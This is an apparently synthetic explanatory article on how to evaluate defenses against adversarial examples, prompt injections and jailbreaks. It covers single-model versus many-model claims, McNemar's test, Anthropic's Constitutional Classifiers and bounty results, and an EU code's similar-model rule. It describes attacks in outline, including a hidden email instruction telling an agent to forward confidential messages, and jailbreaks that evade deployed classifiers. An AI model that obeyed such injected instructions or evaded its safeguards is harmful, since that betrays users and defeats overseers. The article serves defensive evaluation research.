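# Testing a Defense on One Model or on Many: What Each Kind of Evaluation Can Show

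## What a defense evaluation measures, and the two questions it can answer

In machine learning, an attack is an input that someone constructs to make a trained model misbehave, and a defense is a method meant to make such attacks harder. A defense evaluation measures how much harder they become. Researchers can attack a single trained model with and without the defense, or apply the defense to many models and see how the benefit varies. A company about to release a product mostly needs the single-model test. Someone who proposes a method for general use needs something closer to the many-model test, because other people will apply the method to models its inventor never saw.

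### An attack on an image and an attack in an email

The field's standard example comes from image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adversarial example as an image that differs very little from an ordinary one but that the network classifies wrongly; to a person, the two look alike. They trained an ordinary network to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could shift each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in their guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that small changes of this kind can often reduce a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing or below.

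The best-known defense is adversarial training. At each training step, a search procedure finds the small change to each image that raises the network's error most. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. A network trained this way still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Most of the other defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined did far worse. Of the nine from one 2018 conference, seven relied on denying the attacker useful gradients, which show which way to change a pixel. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the seventh partially.

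An attack on a language model consists of words. Anthropic describes a user who asks an AI agent, a model that can act on web pages and email, to draft replies to meeting requests. One of the emails contains an instruction, in white text the user can't see, to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. Anthropic defends against such attacks, called prompt injections, partly by training the model to ignore the instructions and partly with classifiers that scan untrusted content and flag suspected injections.

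### Models, systems, runs and threat models

Here, a model is one trained network with fixed weights. Users interact with a system, which is the model together with its system prompt, filters and settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes much the same distinction. So does the European Union text collected in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to count as a system.

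This difference affects which products a result applies to. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A test of how the weights behave is therefore evidence about both products, but a test of Fable's biology safeguards does not carry over to Mythos. When Anthropic announced the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the two share a model.

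A training run is one execution of a training procedure, and it yields one model. Several runs can share a recipe (the data, architecture and settings) but differ in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 models from 25 data recipes for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using three pretraining seeds per recipe and two seeds for the safety training that follows. (A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model comply with a request it should refuse.) The paper observes that jailbreak benchmarks test one checkpoint, meaning a model with fixed weights, and then treat the result as a property of the data and the safety training. The benchmark itself gives no evidence that the result holds for other models trained with the same recipe.

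A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the CIFAR-10 case, the attacker wants any wrong label, can change each pixel by up to 0.031, and knows the architecture, the weights and the defense. Carlini and colleagues count the threat model as part of the defense, because without one the claim that the defense works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also hold that the attacker should always know how the defense works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still uses this vocabulary in its taxonomy, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

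The designer of an adaptive attack studies the particular defense and tunes the attack against it. The seven defenses that hid their gradients had seemed to withstand strong standard attacks, but Athalye and colleagues broke them with attacks written for the way each one interfered with the gradient. Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

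### The defense effect

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants. The effect of a defense on a model m is the drop in that rate under one and the same threat model:

Δ(m) = ASR(m, no defense) − ASR(m, defense)

For example, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports, according to VentureBeat, that prompt injections hijacked the model's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Δ was therefore 31 percentage points. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser test scenarios for the later Claude Opus 5.

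With a filter or a safety prompt, m is the same network in both terms. A network adversarially trained from scratch never existed without its defense, so the evaluator has to compare two networks trained the same way except for the defense. Δ then includes any chance difference between the two training runs as well as the effect of the defense.

Δ also means little without its threat model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate the way medical statisticians treat a survival rate in a trial, as an estimate of some quantity in a larger population. The threat model defines that quantity by specifying what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker makes and how often, and under what conditions the attacker works. Comparing success rates that estimate different quantities is like comparing three-year survival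 under one treatment with two-year survival under another. One published study made this kind of comparison when it rated its own jailbreak method at 89% and an older one at 31% on the same Llama 2 model. The new method could pick the best of 392 sampled responses, while the old one got a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

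The same defense on the same model can give very different values of Δ, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 5% without the defense and 1% with it, independently of the others. With one attempt, Δ is 4 points. With 50 attempts, the attacker's success rates are about 92% and 39%, so Δ is 53 points. With 392 attempts, Δ falls to about 2 points, because the attacker nearly always succeeds even against the defense.

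Measurement error also affects the result, because in most language-model tests another program, the judge, decides whether a response counts as a success. If the judge catches a share t of the true successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, then a true success rate α is measured on average as tα + f(1 − α). A judge that makes the same errors on defended and undefended responses multiplies Δ by t − f, so with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 a true effect of 20 points is measured as 16. Unequal errors are a more serious problem. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed exactly half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. If those systems were the defended and undefended versions of one model, respectively, a defense with no effect would appear to lower the attack success rate by 14 points. A defense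 that changes how a model words its refusals could plausibly cause such unequal errors.

Δ also doesn't measure how much the defense reduces the model's usefulness. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for accuracy on ordinary inputs alongside every robustness figure. For language models, the matching figure is over-refusal, the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

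### One named model, or a distribution over models

A deployment claim is that one named model or system, m, is now harder to attack, so it concerns Δ(m) for that m alone. A method claim concerns a class of models, some of which nobody has tested. Since Δ(m) can differ for every model in the class, a method claim has to be about how those values are distributed. It could be about their average, the smallest value, or the share of models for which Δ(m) exceeds some useful level. The smallest value matters to a regulator considering whether to make the defense compulsory. The share matters to a developer with a single model to protect, because it is the developer's chance of benefiting.

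Figures that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 show how much these can differ. The company ran an automated attacker against its browser agent, with 100 attempts per test environment. It tested four models with no safeguards, with its old safeguards and with improved ones. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The last two columns give Δ in percentage points.

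| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards | Δ, old | Δ, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.4 | 6.6 |

The improved safeguards look good on both their average gain of 10 points and their worst case of 6.6. The old ones averaged just under 2 points, and only the two Sonnet models gained more than 1. An evaluation of the old safeguards on Sonnet 4 alone would have correctly found a modest but real benefit for that model, while one on Opus 4.5 alone would have correctly found a difference small enough to be chance.

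Some of the variation comes from measuring Δ in percentage points. Opus 4.5 has the smallest Δ under the improved safeguards largely because its starting rate was the lowest. Proportionally, the safeguards reduced its rate slightly more than Haiku's. A claim about a method should therefore specify whether it means percentage points or proportions. These rates also cannot be compared with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8. That figure probably reflects a harder test, since the unprotected rate falls from one generation to the next in the newer results.

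All four models belong to Anthropic's Claude family, so the four rows are fairly good evidence that these safeguards help Claude models, but only weak evidence that they would help another company's agent. Anthropic calls its attacker adaptive because it tries and combines many techniques known to work. Carlini and colleagues use the word more strictly, for an attack designed specifically against the defense being tested. Under such an attack, the safeguards might have smaller effects in every row.

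### Dietterich's nine questions

The difference between judging a trained network and judging the method behind it is older than most research on adversarial examples. In 1998 Dietterich, in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into nine. The sorting starts from whether the researcher cares about one application domain or several. Within one domain it separates classifiers from learning algorithms. A classifier assigns an input to a class; a learning algorithm takes a set of labeled examples and constructs a classifier. The researcher may then want to estimate how accurate something is or to choose between two candidates, and may have enough data for a separate test set or too little. That gives eight questions:

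| | Estimate accuracy | Choose between two |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Questions 1 (much data) and 2 (little data) | Questions 3 and 4 |
| Learning algorithms | Questions 5 and 6 | Questions 7 and 8 |

Question 9 is which of two algorithms will produce more accurate classifiers in new domains, given data from several others. Dietterich called it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning" and left it to future research.

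Two hypothetical products show why the rows differ. A medical instrument company wants to sell a device that classifies blood cells. Its engineers collect cells, have an expert label them, train a classifier and build it into the instrument. Every buyer gets that one classifier, so the company should find the best classifier it can and measure its accuracy. Buyers don't need to know how well the learning algorithm would have done on other cells. The other product is an email program that filters junk mail. Each user flags unwanted messages, and the program periodically relearns its rules from them. The company ships a learning algorithm, and the classifiers its users will rely on are trained later.

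A deployment claim corresponds to the blood-cell instrument example, and a method claim to the mail program example. In applying Dietterich's scheme to defenses, attack success rate replaces accuracy, the model replaces the classifier, and the defense, a procedure that people apply to models, replaces the learning algorithm. Dietterich noted that his questions also apply to performance measures other than error rate. Attacking one network before and after hardening is then a case of Question 3, for which he describes McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the examples that only one of them gets wrong. Asking whether a defense would help on new training runs of the same recipe is close to Question 7, and asking whether it would help on other architectures or model families resembles Question 9.

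Dietterich lists four sources of random variation that a test has to allow for: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm (such as the random starting weights of a neural network) and mislabeled test examples. Judge errors are the modern form of mislabeled test examples. Researchers can see the variation from training data and starting weights only by running the algorithm several times. Testing ten thousand more attack prompts on the same network will estimate Δ more precisely for that network, but it won't show how Δ would change with another seed.

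Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed how large this effect can be in neural networks. For each of seven language-tagging tasks, they trained 100,000 networks with identical code and settings but different random numbers. They assigned half of the networks to "approach A" and half to a supposed rival that was in fact identical, then compared pairs. A significance test that should give a false positive 5% of the time found a difference in 11% to 34% of the pairs, depending on the task. Comparing the best of 50 runs from each side, chosen on separate development data, only reduced this to between 9% and 29%. The test was sound, but it only establishes that one particular network will probably beat another on further data, not that one approach is better. Anyone who trains one network with a defense and one without,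 and then credits the whole difference to the defense, risks the same mistake.

People also reason from general results to a single system. Dietterich describes researchers who have too little data to test their classifier, so they estimate how well the algorithm performs in general and use that as their estimate for the classifier. An operator who lacks the resources for a serious attack on its own system similarly relies on how the defense performed on other models. That is reasonable if the defense's effect varies little between models, but it becomes riskier as the variation grows.

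The parallel with accuracy is imperfect, because Dietterich assumes that test examples come independently from a fixed distribution, whereas an attacker changes tactics once a defense is in place. Any measured attack success rate is therefore a lower bound, since a better attack might succeed more often. If the attack suits the undefended model and not the defended one, Δ comes out too large. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to defeat a defense, while its designer has to show that no attack succeeds. A method claim is therefore uncertain about both untested models and untested attacks, and testing more models does not reduce the uncertainty about attacks.

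### What the evaluation is for

The practice of starting a defense evaluation from its purpose and threat model comes largely from Carlini and colleagues, who name three common reasons to study defenses. The first is that somebody will attack the system, as spammers attack spam filters. The second is to find out how a model behaves in the worst case, even when it has no enemy. Random testing is poor at this. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an adversary searching for it may find it. The third is to measure progress toward human abilities, since networks that match people on ordinary images fail on altered images that people have little trouble with.

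They argue that the purpose of an evaluation should determine its design. Protecting a particular spam detector from outsiders who cannot inspect the model calls for a very different evaluation from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. Their example concerns attackers, but the argument also applies to the choice of models. The spam detector's operator has one system to protect and can put the whole budget into attacking it. Researchers who want to know whether machine learning is getting closer to human vision care about learning methods, so any single network is just a sample to them.

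Their checklist gives little help with this side of the problem. It covers the attack in detail: state the threat model, attack adaptively, confirm that the attack has run long enough, and release the exact trained model evaluated. Some items require other trained networks, such as a similar undefended model to attack for comparison, or a substitute model on which to prepare attacks that may carry over to the defended one. But the checklist doesn't include retraining the defended model with another seed to see whether the result repeats. This omission doesn't matter for a deployment claim, but it leaves researchers making a method claim without guidance on how many models to test or which ones. Authors also often leave the class of models unstated, so a small change of wording can greatly widen a claim.

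| Claim | Models it refers to | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| "This system is safer now" | One model with its present prompt, filters and settings | Δ is large for this system |
| "This model is harder to attack" | One set of weights, in whatever system uses it | Δ stays large when prompt, filters and settings change |
| "Training with this defense gives more robust models" | All runs of one recipe, whatever the seed | Δ is large across runs, including new ones |
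| "This safeguard works on our models" | One developer's model family | Δ is large across the family, including members not tested |
| "This method works on language models" | Many families, architectures and sizes | Δ has a good average, worst case or share of useful effects over the whole class |
| "This method works on future models" | Models that nobody has trained yet | The same, and future models resemble the tested ones in whatever makes the defense work |

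## Testing one network before and after hardening

To support a deployment claim, a team needs to test only one system, attacking it with and without the defense under the same conditions. The main difficulty is keeping the conditions the same, because the team can easily change something besides the defense between the two rounds of attacks.

### The order of work

Before running any attacks, the evaluator writes down the threat model, including how good an answer must be to count as a success, and fixes the system's settings. These include the system prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. An evaluator who decides these points after seeing the results may unintentionally favor the defense.

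The measured success of an attack depends heavily on how good an answer must be to count. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two kinds of jailbreak. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguards this way is in effect getting help from a weaker model, so a judge that checks only whether the model refused will overstate the attacker's success.

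The evaluator next attacks the undefended system and records the outcome of each request, because the later comparison depends on individual outcomes as well as the overall rate. If the model samples its words at random, one pass may not be enough. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran one safety benchmark five times on the same models and found that the results varied enough for chance to change a researcher's interpretation. One model refused a hateful request on one pass and complied with it on another.

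The developer then applies the defense without changing anything else, and the attacker starts again. This time the attack has to be adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows how the defense works and has time to develop attacks against it.

Adapting the attack makes the comparison harder, because a prompt tuned to one version may work poorly on the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a random tenth of the queries that volunteer attackers had sent to a model protected by filters, and replayed them on less protected versions. Only about 14% succeeded against the model with no filters, and about 16% against a version with no safety training. The attackers had probably altered their questions so much to get past the filters that even a fully cooperative answer contained little of the forbidden information. With both filters on, the rate was 0.5%, so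 Δ was 13.5 percentage points. On a different set of prompts, that the team chose because they worked on a model without safety training, Δ for a later version of the same defense was more than 80 points.

A fairer method is to let the attacker tune separately against each version with the same budget, then compare, for each harmful request, whether the attacker got each version to answer it.

The last step is to measure the defense's side effects. The evaluator sends harmless requests to both versions, including some close to the forbidden topic, where mistakes are most likely. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested a defense that puts one example of a harmful question and a refusal in front of every prompt. The share of harmless requests that the models answered fell from 73% to 41%. On new attacks, the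 models lost about as many harmless answers as harmful ones, so the defense had mostly made them refuse more of everything. The evaluator should also run ordinary capability tests if a defense changes the weights, and measure the added computing time and delay if it is a filter.

### McNemar's test on 400 prompts

Suppose an evaluator tries 400 attack prompts once on each version. Before hardening 160 succeed, and afterward 40 do, so the attack success rate falls from 40% to 10%. Comparing the results prompt by prompt gives this table:

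| | Succeeds after | Fails after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds before | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Fails before | 10 | 230 | 240 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the 140 prompts whose outcome changed. If the defense made no difference, a changed prompt would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and the evaluator would expect about 70 of each. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

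χ² = (|130 − 10| − 1)² / (130 + 10) = 119² / 140 ≈ 101

Subtracting 1 corrects for using a continuous distribution to approximate whole-number counts. If the defense had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 101 all but rules out chance as the explanation.

The size of the fall matters more than its significance. It is (130 − 10)/400, or 30 points, and its standard error is

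√(130 + 10 − (130 − 10)²/400) / 400 = √104 / 400 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 25 to 35 points. Using a separate set of 400 prompts for each version would have given a standard error of about 2.9 points. Pairing helps because a prompt that works on one version is more likely than average to work on the other.

The ten prompts that succeeded only after hardening are worth reading one by one. A filter can only block answers, so if the defense is a filter, these successes must come from random sampling or judge errors. Additional training, however, can create weaknesses that the original model didn't have. The evaluator can run the undefended version twice and compare the runs to find out how many prompts change outcome by chance.

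All these calculations assume that the prompts are drawn independently from the population of attacks that the threat model describes. Under that assumption, the interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of model or training run, since all 800 results come from one network and its hardened version. It also doesn't account for an attacker who later finds a better method.

### Crediting the fall to the defense

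A fall of 30 points is enough to support the claim that the hardened version is harder to attack, but it does not establish that the defense caused the fall. The cause may not matter much to the system's owner, but it will matter to anyone who plans to use the defense again.

The problem is greatest when the defense works through training, because any additional training can change how often a model complies with harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related material removed. When given 440 unsafe instructions, the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more of them than the originals had in every case. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which outsiders can fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, became less harmful, probably because OpenAI builds safety measures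 into the process. A developer who fine-tunes a model as a defense therefore can't assume that the same amount of ordinary training would have left the attack success rate unchanged.

To separate the effect of a defense from the effect of further training, researchers can train a comparison model from the same starting weights, with the same settings and amount of training, but without the defense. If the defense consists of mixing refusals of harmful requests into ordinary conversations, the comparison model gets more ordinary conversations in place of the refusals. If the original model's attack success rate is 40%, the hardened model's is 10% and the comparison model's is 48%, the refusals account for a reduction of 38 points, because training without them would have raised the rate by 8 points. If the comparison model's rate is instead 25%, the refusals account for only 15 points of the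 reduction, and the other 15 came from the training in general.

Fraser and colleagues used a control of this kind to find out why fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful. The cause could have been the new material or the mechanics of fine-tuning, such as storing the weights at lower precision. They had the Llama model answer the same questions, then trained it on its own answers. It ended up much less harmful than after training on the human-written answers, and with one of the two collections its harmfulness at first fell below the original level. The mechanics were the same in both cases, so the new material was the main cause.

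A filter needs no comparison model, because it leaves the weights untouched. The evaluator can simply switch it off.

Both rounds must also use the same judge program with the same instructions. Helm and colleagues used two judges. One counted any response of at least ten characters as a success unless it contained one of 30 refusal phrases. The other asked a language model whether the response gave real help. Both judges ranked the models in much the same order, but the phrase-matching judge recorded higher success rates. Switching from the phrase-matching judge to the language-model judge between rounds would have made a useless defense look effective.

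Even with the same judge throughout, the comparison can be biased if the defense changes how the model writes. The measured loss of harmless answers from the example-refusal defense was 32 points with the phrase-matching judge and 21 with the language-model judge. One possible reason is that models copied the wording of the example refusal, so phrase matching detected more of their refusals.

Finally, the attack prompts used for testing must be different from the ones used in hardening. Otherwise a classifier that has only learned those prompts will look like one that recognizes attacks in general. In one experiment, Helm and colleagues chose the best example refusal for each system using 99 attacks and measured the result on the same 99, which probably overstates the benefit somewhat. In their larger experiment, on 82 models, 30 of the attacks used to make the choice were also in the test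 set of 550, but removing them didn't change any of the comparisons.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is good evidence that the repair works against this technique but weak evidence about any other, because Anthropic built the classifier to stop this one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so the old over-refusal figures no longer apply.

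### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of a before-and-after test on a commercial model. Each classifier is a language model fine-tuned to recognize dangerous content. In the first version, one classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the answer as the model produced it and could stop the answer partway. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses this list to generate harmful and harmless conversations. Anthropic then translates and rephrases them, adds known jailbreak styles, and trains the classifiers on the results.

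The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues reason that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. An attack that works on one question in ten would therefore be of little use to a novice.

Anthropic first tested a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get ten forbidden questions answered. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unrestricted model provides.

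The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. One report at first seemed to have succeeded completely, but the surrounding software had kept sending up to 128 tokens (short pieces of words) of text after the classifier flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

The well-known before-and-after figures come from a different system. Anthropic built its classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, limited its constitution to chemical weapons, and used it to protect a newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team combined known jailbreaking techniques to produce attacks on ten questions and kept those that worked on a model without safety training. They set aside for testing 5,681 attacks whose techniques did not appear in the classifiers' training data. The classifiers cut the attack success rate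 from 86% to less than 5%. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the lower figure as 4.4%.

The classifiers had moderate drawbacks. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic could not distinguish from chance. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

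This design meets most of the conditions for a sound test. Both terms of Δ use the same model and the same grading, and the attacks use techniques new to the classifiers. The team set the classifiers' blocking thresholds using its collection of jailbreaks, but it adjusted only a few numbers against thousands of prompts, so the thresholds could overfit only slightly.

A bigger weakness is that all the attacks concern the same ten questions. Treating the 5,681 attacks as independent gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point on the 4.4%, but the questions differ a lot in difficulty. In the prototype's trial, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. A different ten questions could easily have moved the result by several points.

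In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The automated test results had not indicated that this would happen, because no single technique had gotten the model to answer all ten questions in that test. Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because a grader told participants at once whether an answer counted, and the company didn't update the classifiers during the week.

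In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues introduced the second generation, which replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that evaluates each answer together with its prompt. To save computing time, they added a lighter screening stage before the full classifier. In the final system, this stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The team compared four systems by the number of "high-risk" jailbreaks that paid testers found. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

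| System | Protected model | High-risk jailbreaks found | Queries by testers | Refusals on real traffic | Classifier computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and answer judged together | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, in two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
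| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The saving in computation is very large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain than it appears from the table. At the first system's rate of 13 jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, testers would find 3.7 in 198,000 on average, and by chance they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The protected model, the questions and the terms of the bounty also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues believe the change of model matters little, because the classifiers determine most of the system's robustness.

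They also report that experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers had found none for that system, so their failure to find one for the final system provides only limited reassurance.

The size of the drop in refusal rates depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original, but this compares it with the 0.38-percentage-point rise measured in 2025. In the 2026 comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

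Several of these conclusions apply only to the system Anthropic tested. The final probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a different model would need its own probe and a new test. The refusal rate depends on the thresholds and on what Claude's users ask about, so a company whose customers are chemists should expect a higher rate. The attack results concern weapons questions put to a chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues leave open how the classifiers would perform in other settings. Training classifiers on text generated from written rules has now worked on several Claude models, which is some evidence for the general approach, but all of that evidence comes from one developer with one training process.

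### How long the result lasts

A before-and-after result describes a system as it was when it was tested. The operator can make the result out of date by rewriting the system prompt, without changing the weights. Helm and colleagues gave one small open model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts of the kinds businesses use. Some set a tone or persona, some specified an output format or a specialist subject, and some gave safety rules. The team sent the same 2,622 test prompts to each version, and the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across the system prompts.

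With that many prompts, the sampling error in each rate is about one point, so chance explains almost none of this range. The phrase-matching judge may have widened it, since a system prompt that requires a certain format could keep the model from using the listed refusal phrases. Even so, an operator who tests a model under one system prompt and deploys it under another can't rely on the measured rate.

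The choice of defense held up better across versions than the attack success rate did. For each of 21 of the 100 versions, Helm and colleagues selected the most effective example refusal from a pool of 100, and for ten of them it was the same one. Refusals selected on one version also did better than random ones on 91% of the other versions tested, though on the same attacks used to select them. For an operator who changes the system prompt, this suggests keeping the defense but measuring the attack success rate again.

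Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and Fraser and colleagues show that a customer who adapts a hardened open model to some harmless purpose may undo part of the hardening without knowing it. The damage is also hard to predict. The team repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. In the most variable case, a Llama model after four passes through one of the datasets, the share of unsafe instructions it followed ranged from 73% to 82%. Part of the difference came from random sampling of the responses at a temperature of 0.7, but the models also differed at a temperature of zero, where only the seed could be responsible.

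Those nine points are nearly as wide as the whole confidence interval in the 400-prompt example, and that interval does not account for them. Someone who tests one fine-tuned copy and deploys another from a new run faces this uncertainty on top of the published margin of error.

Attackers also improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that, by May 2026, one attack evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier in 92% to 100% of cases on three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, with less than 5% loss of capability. The second-generation classifiers had appeared four months earlier. The earlier trials had correctly measured what their testers could do in the time they had, but an operator who still relied on those results in May would have badly overestimated the protection.

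Developers respond by changing the defense, which also makes the old measurements out of date. After the June repair to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic changed the model's biology classifier too, this time to widen access for legitimate researchers, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This change should reduce over-refusal but could also make attacks easier, so over-refusal and resistance to attack both have to be measured again.

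A new model version can be better in one respect and worse in another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse. For xAI's Grok, expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks in biology on version 4.3 but none on version 4.5. In every other field, version 4.5 had at least as many as version 4.3. Someone who retested only biology would have concluded that the newer version was safer.

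### When one model's evaluation may serve for another

Full evaluations are expensive and new model versions appear every few months, so regulators need a rule for when an old evaluation is good enough. The European Union's rule is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), under the heading "similarly safe or safer models". Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would affect about 5 to 15 companies.

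The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. Developers don't have to repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which mainly helps with successive versions of one model.

The provision on similarly safe models goes further by letting a developer rely on the assessment of a different model. The developer picks a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable, then compares the new model with it for each type of risk. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur. It must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The developer must also not know of any difference in design, behavior or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

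A model that qualifies faces fewer requirements. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that developers must normally have independent outside experts evaluate their models, and are exempt only if the model is similar to one already shown to comply or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. For a qualifying model, the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

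The benchmark condition makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because if the new model knows no more about making weapons than the old one, a successful jailbreak should do no more harm. But the condition doesn't show that the new model is equally hard to jailbreak. Harmless fine-tuning made the open models that Fraser and colleagues tested follow many more unsafe instructions, and a benchmark of weapons knowledge isn't designed to detect that kind of change.

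The condition about known differences is meant to catch such cases, but a developer that hasn't attacked the new model may not know that its safeguards have become weaker. Repeating the before-and-after comparison on the new model would largely solve this problem, with far less work than a full assessment. The Code already requires lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life, which the developer can define by time, amount of training or changes in who has access. Under the Code, developers should also consider the system around the model where they can reasonably foresee it, because that system affects how well the safeguards work.

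## Research claims that one network can support

Researchers can establish some general claims about defenses with only one network, because a single failure disproves a rule and a single success shows that something is possible. A mathematical proof can cover every network, so researchers need only one to show that the proof is useful in practice. A more practical argument for single-model studies is that researchers often have access to only one suitable model.

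### Breaking a defense

If an attacker defeats a defense on one image classifier, that disproves the claim that the defense protects every classifier of the same design, even if it works on all the others. It doesn't disprove the weaker claim that the defense usually helps, which allows for exceptions.

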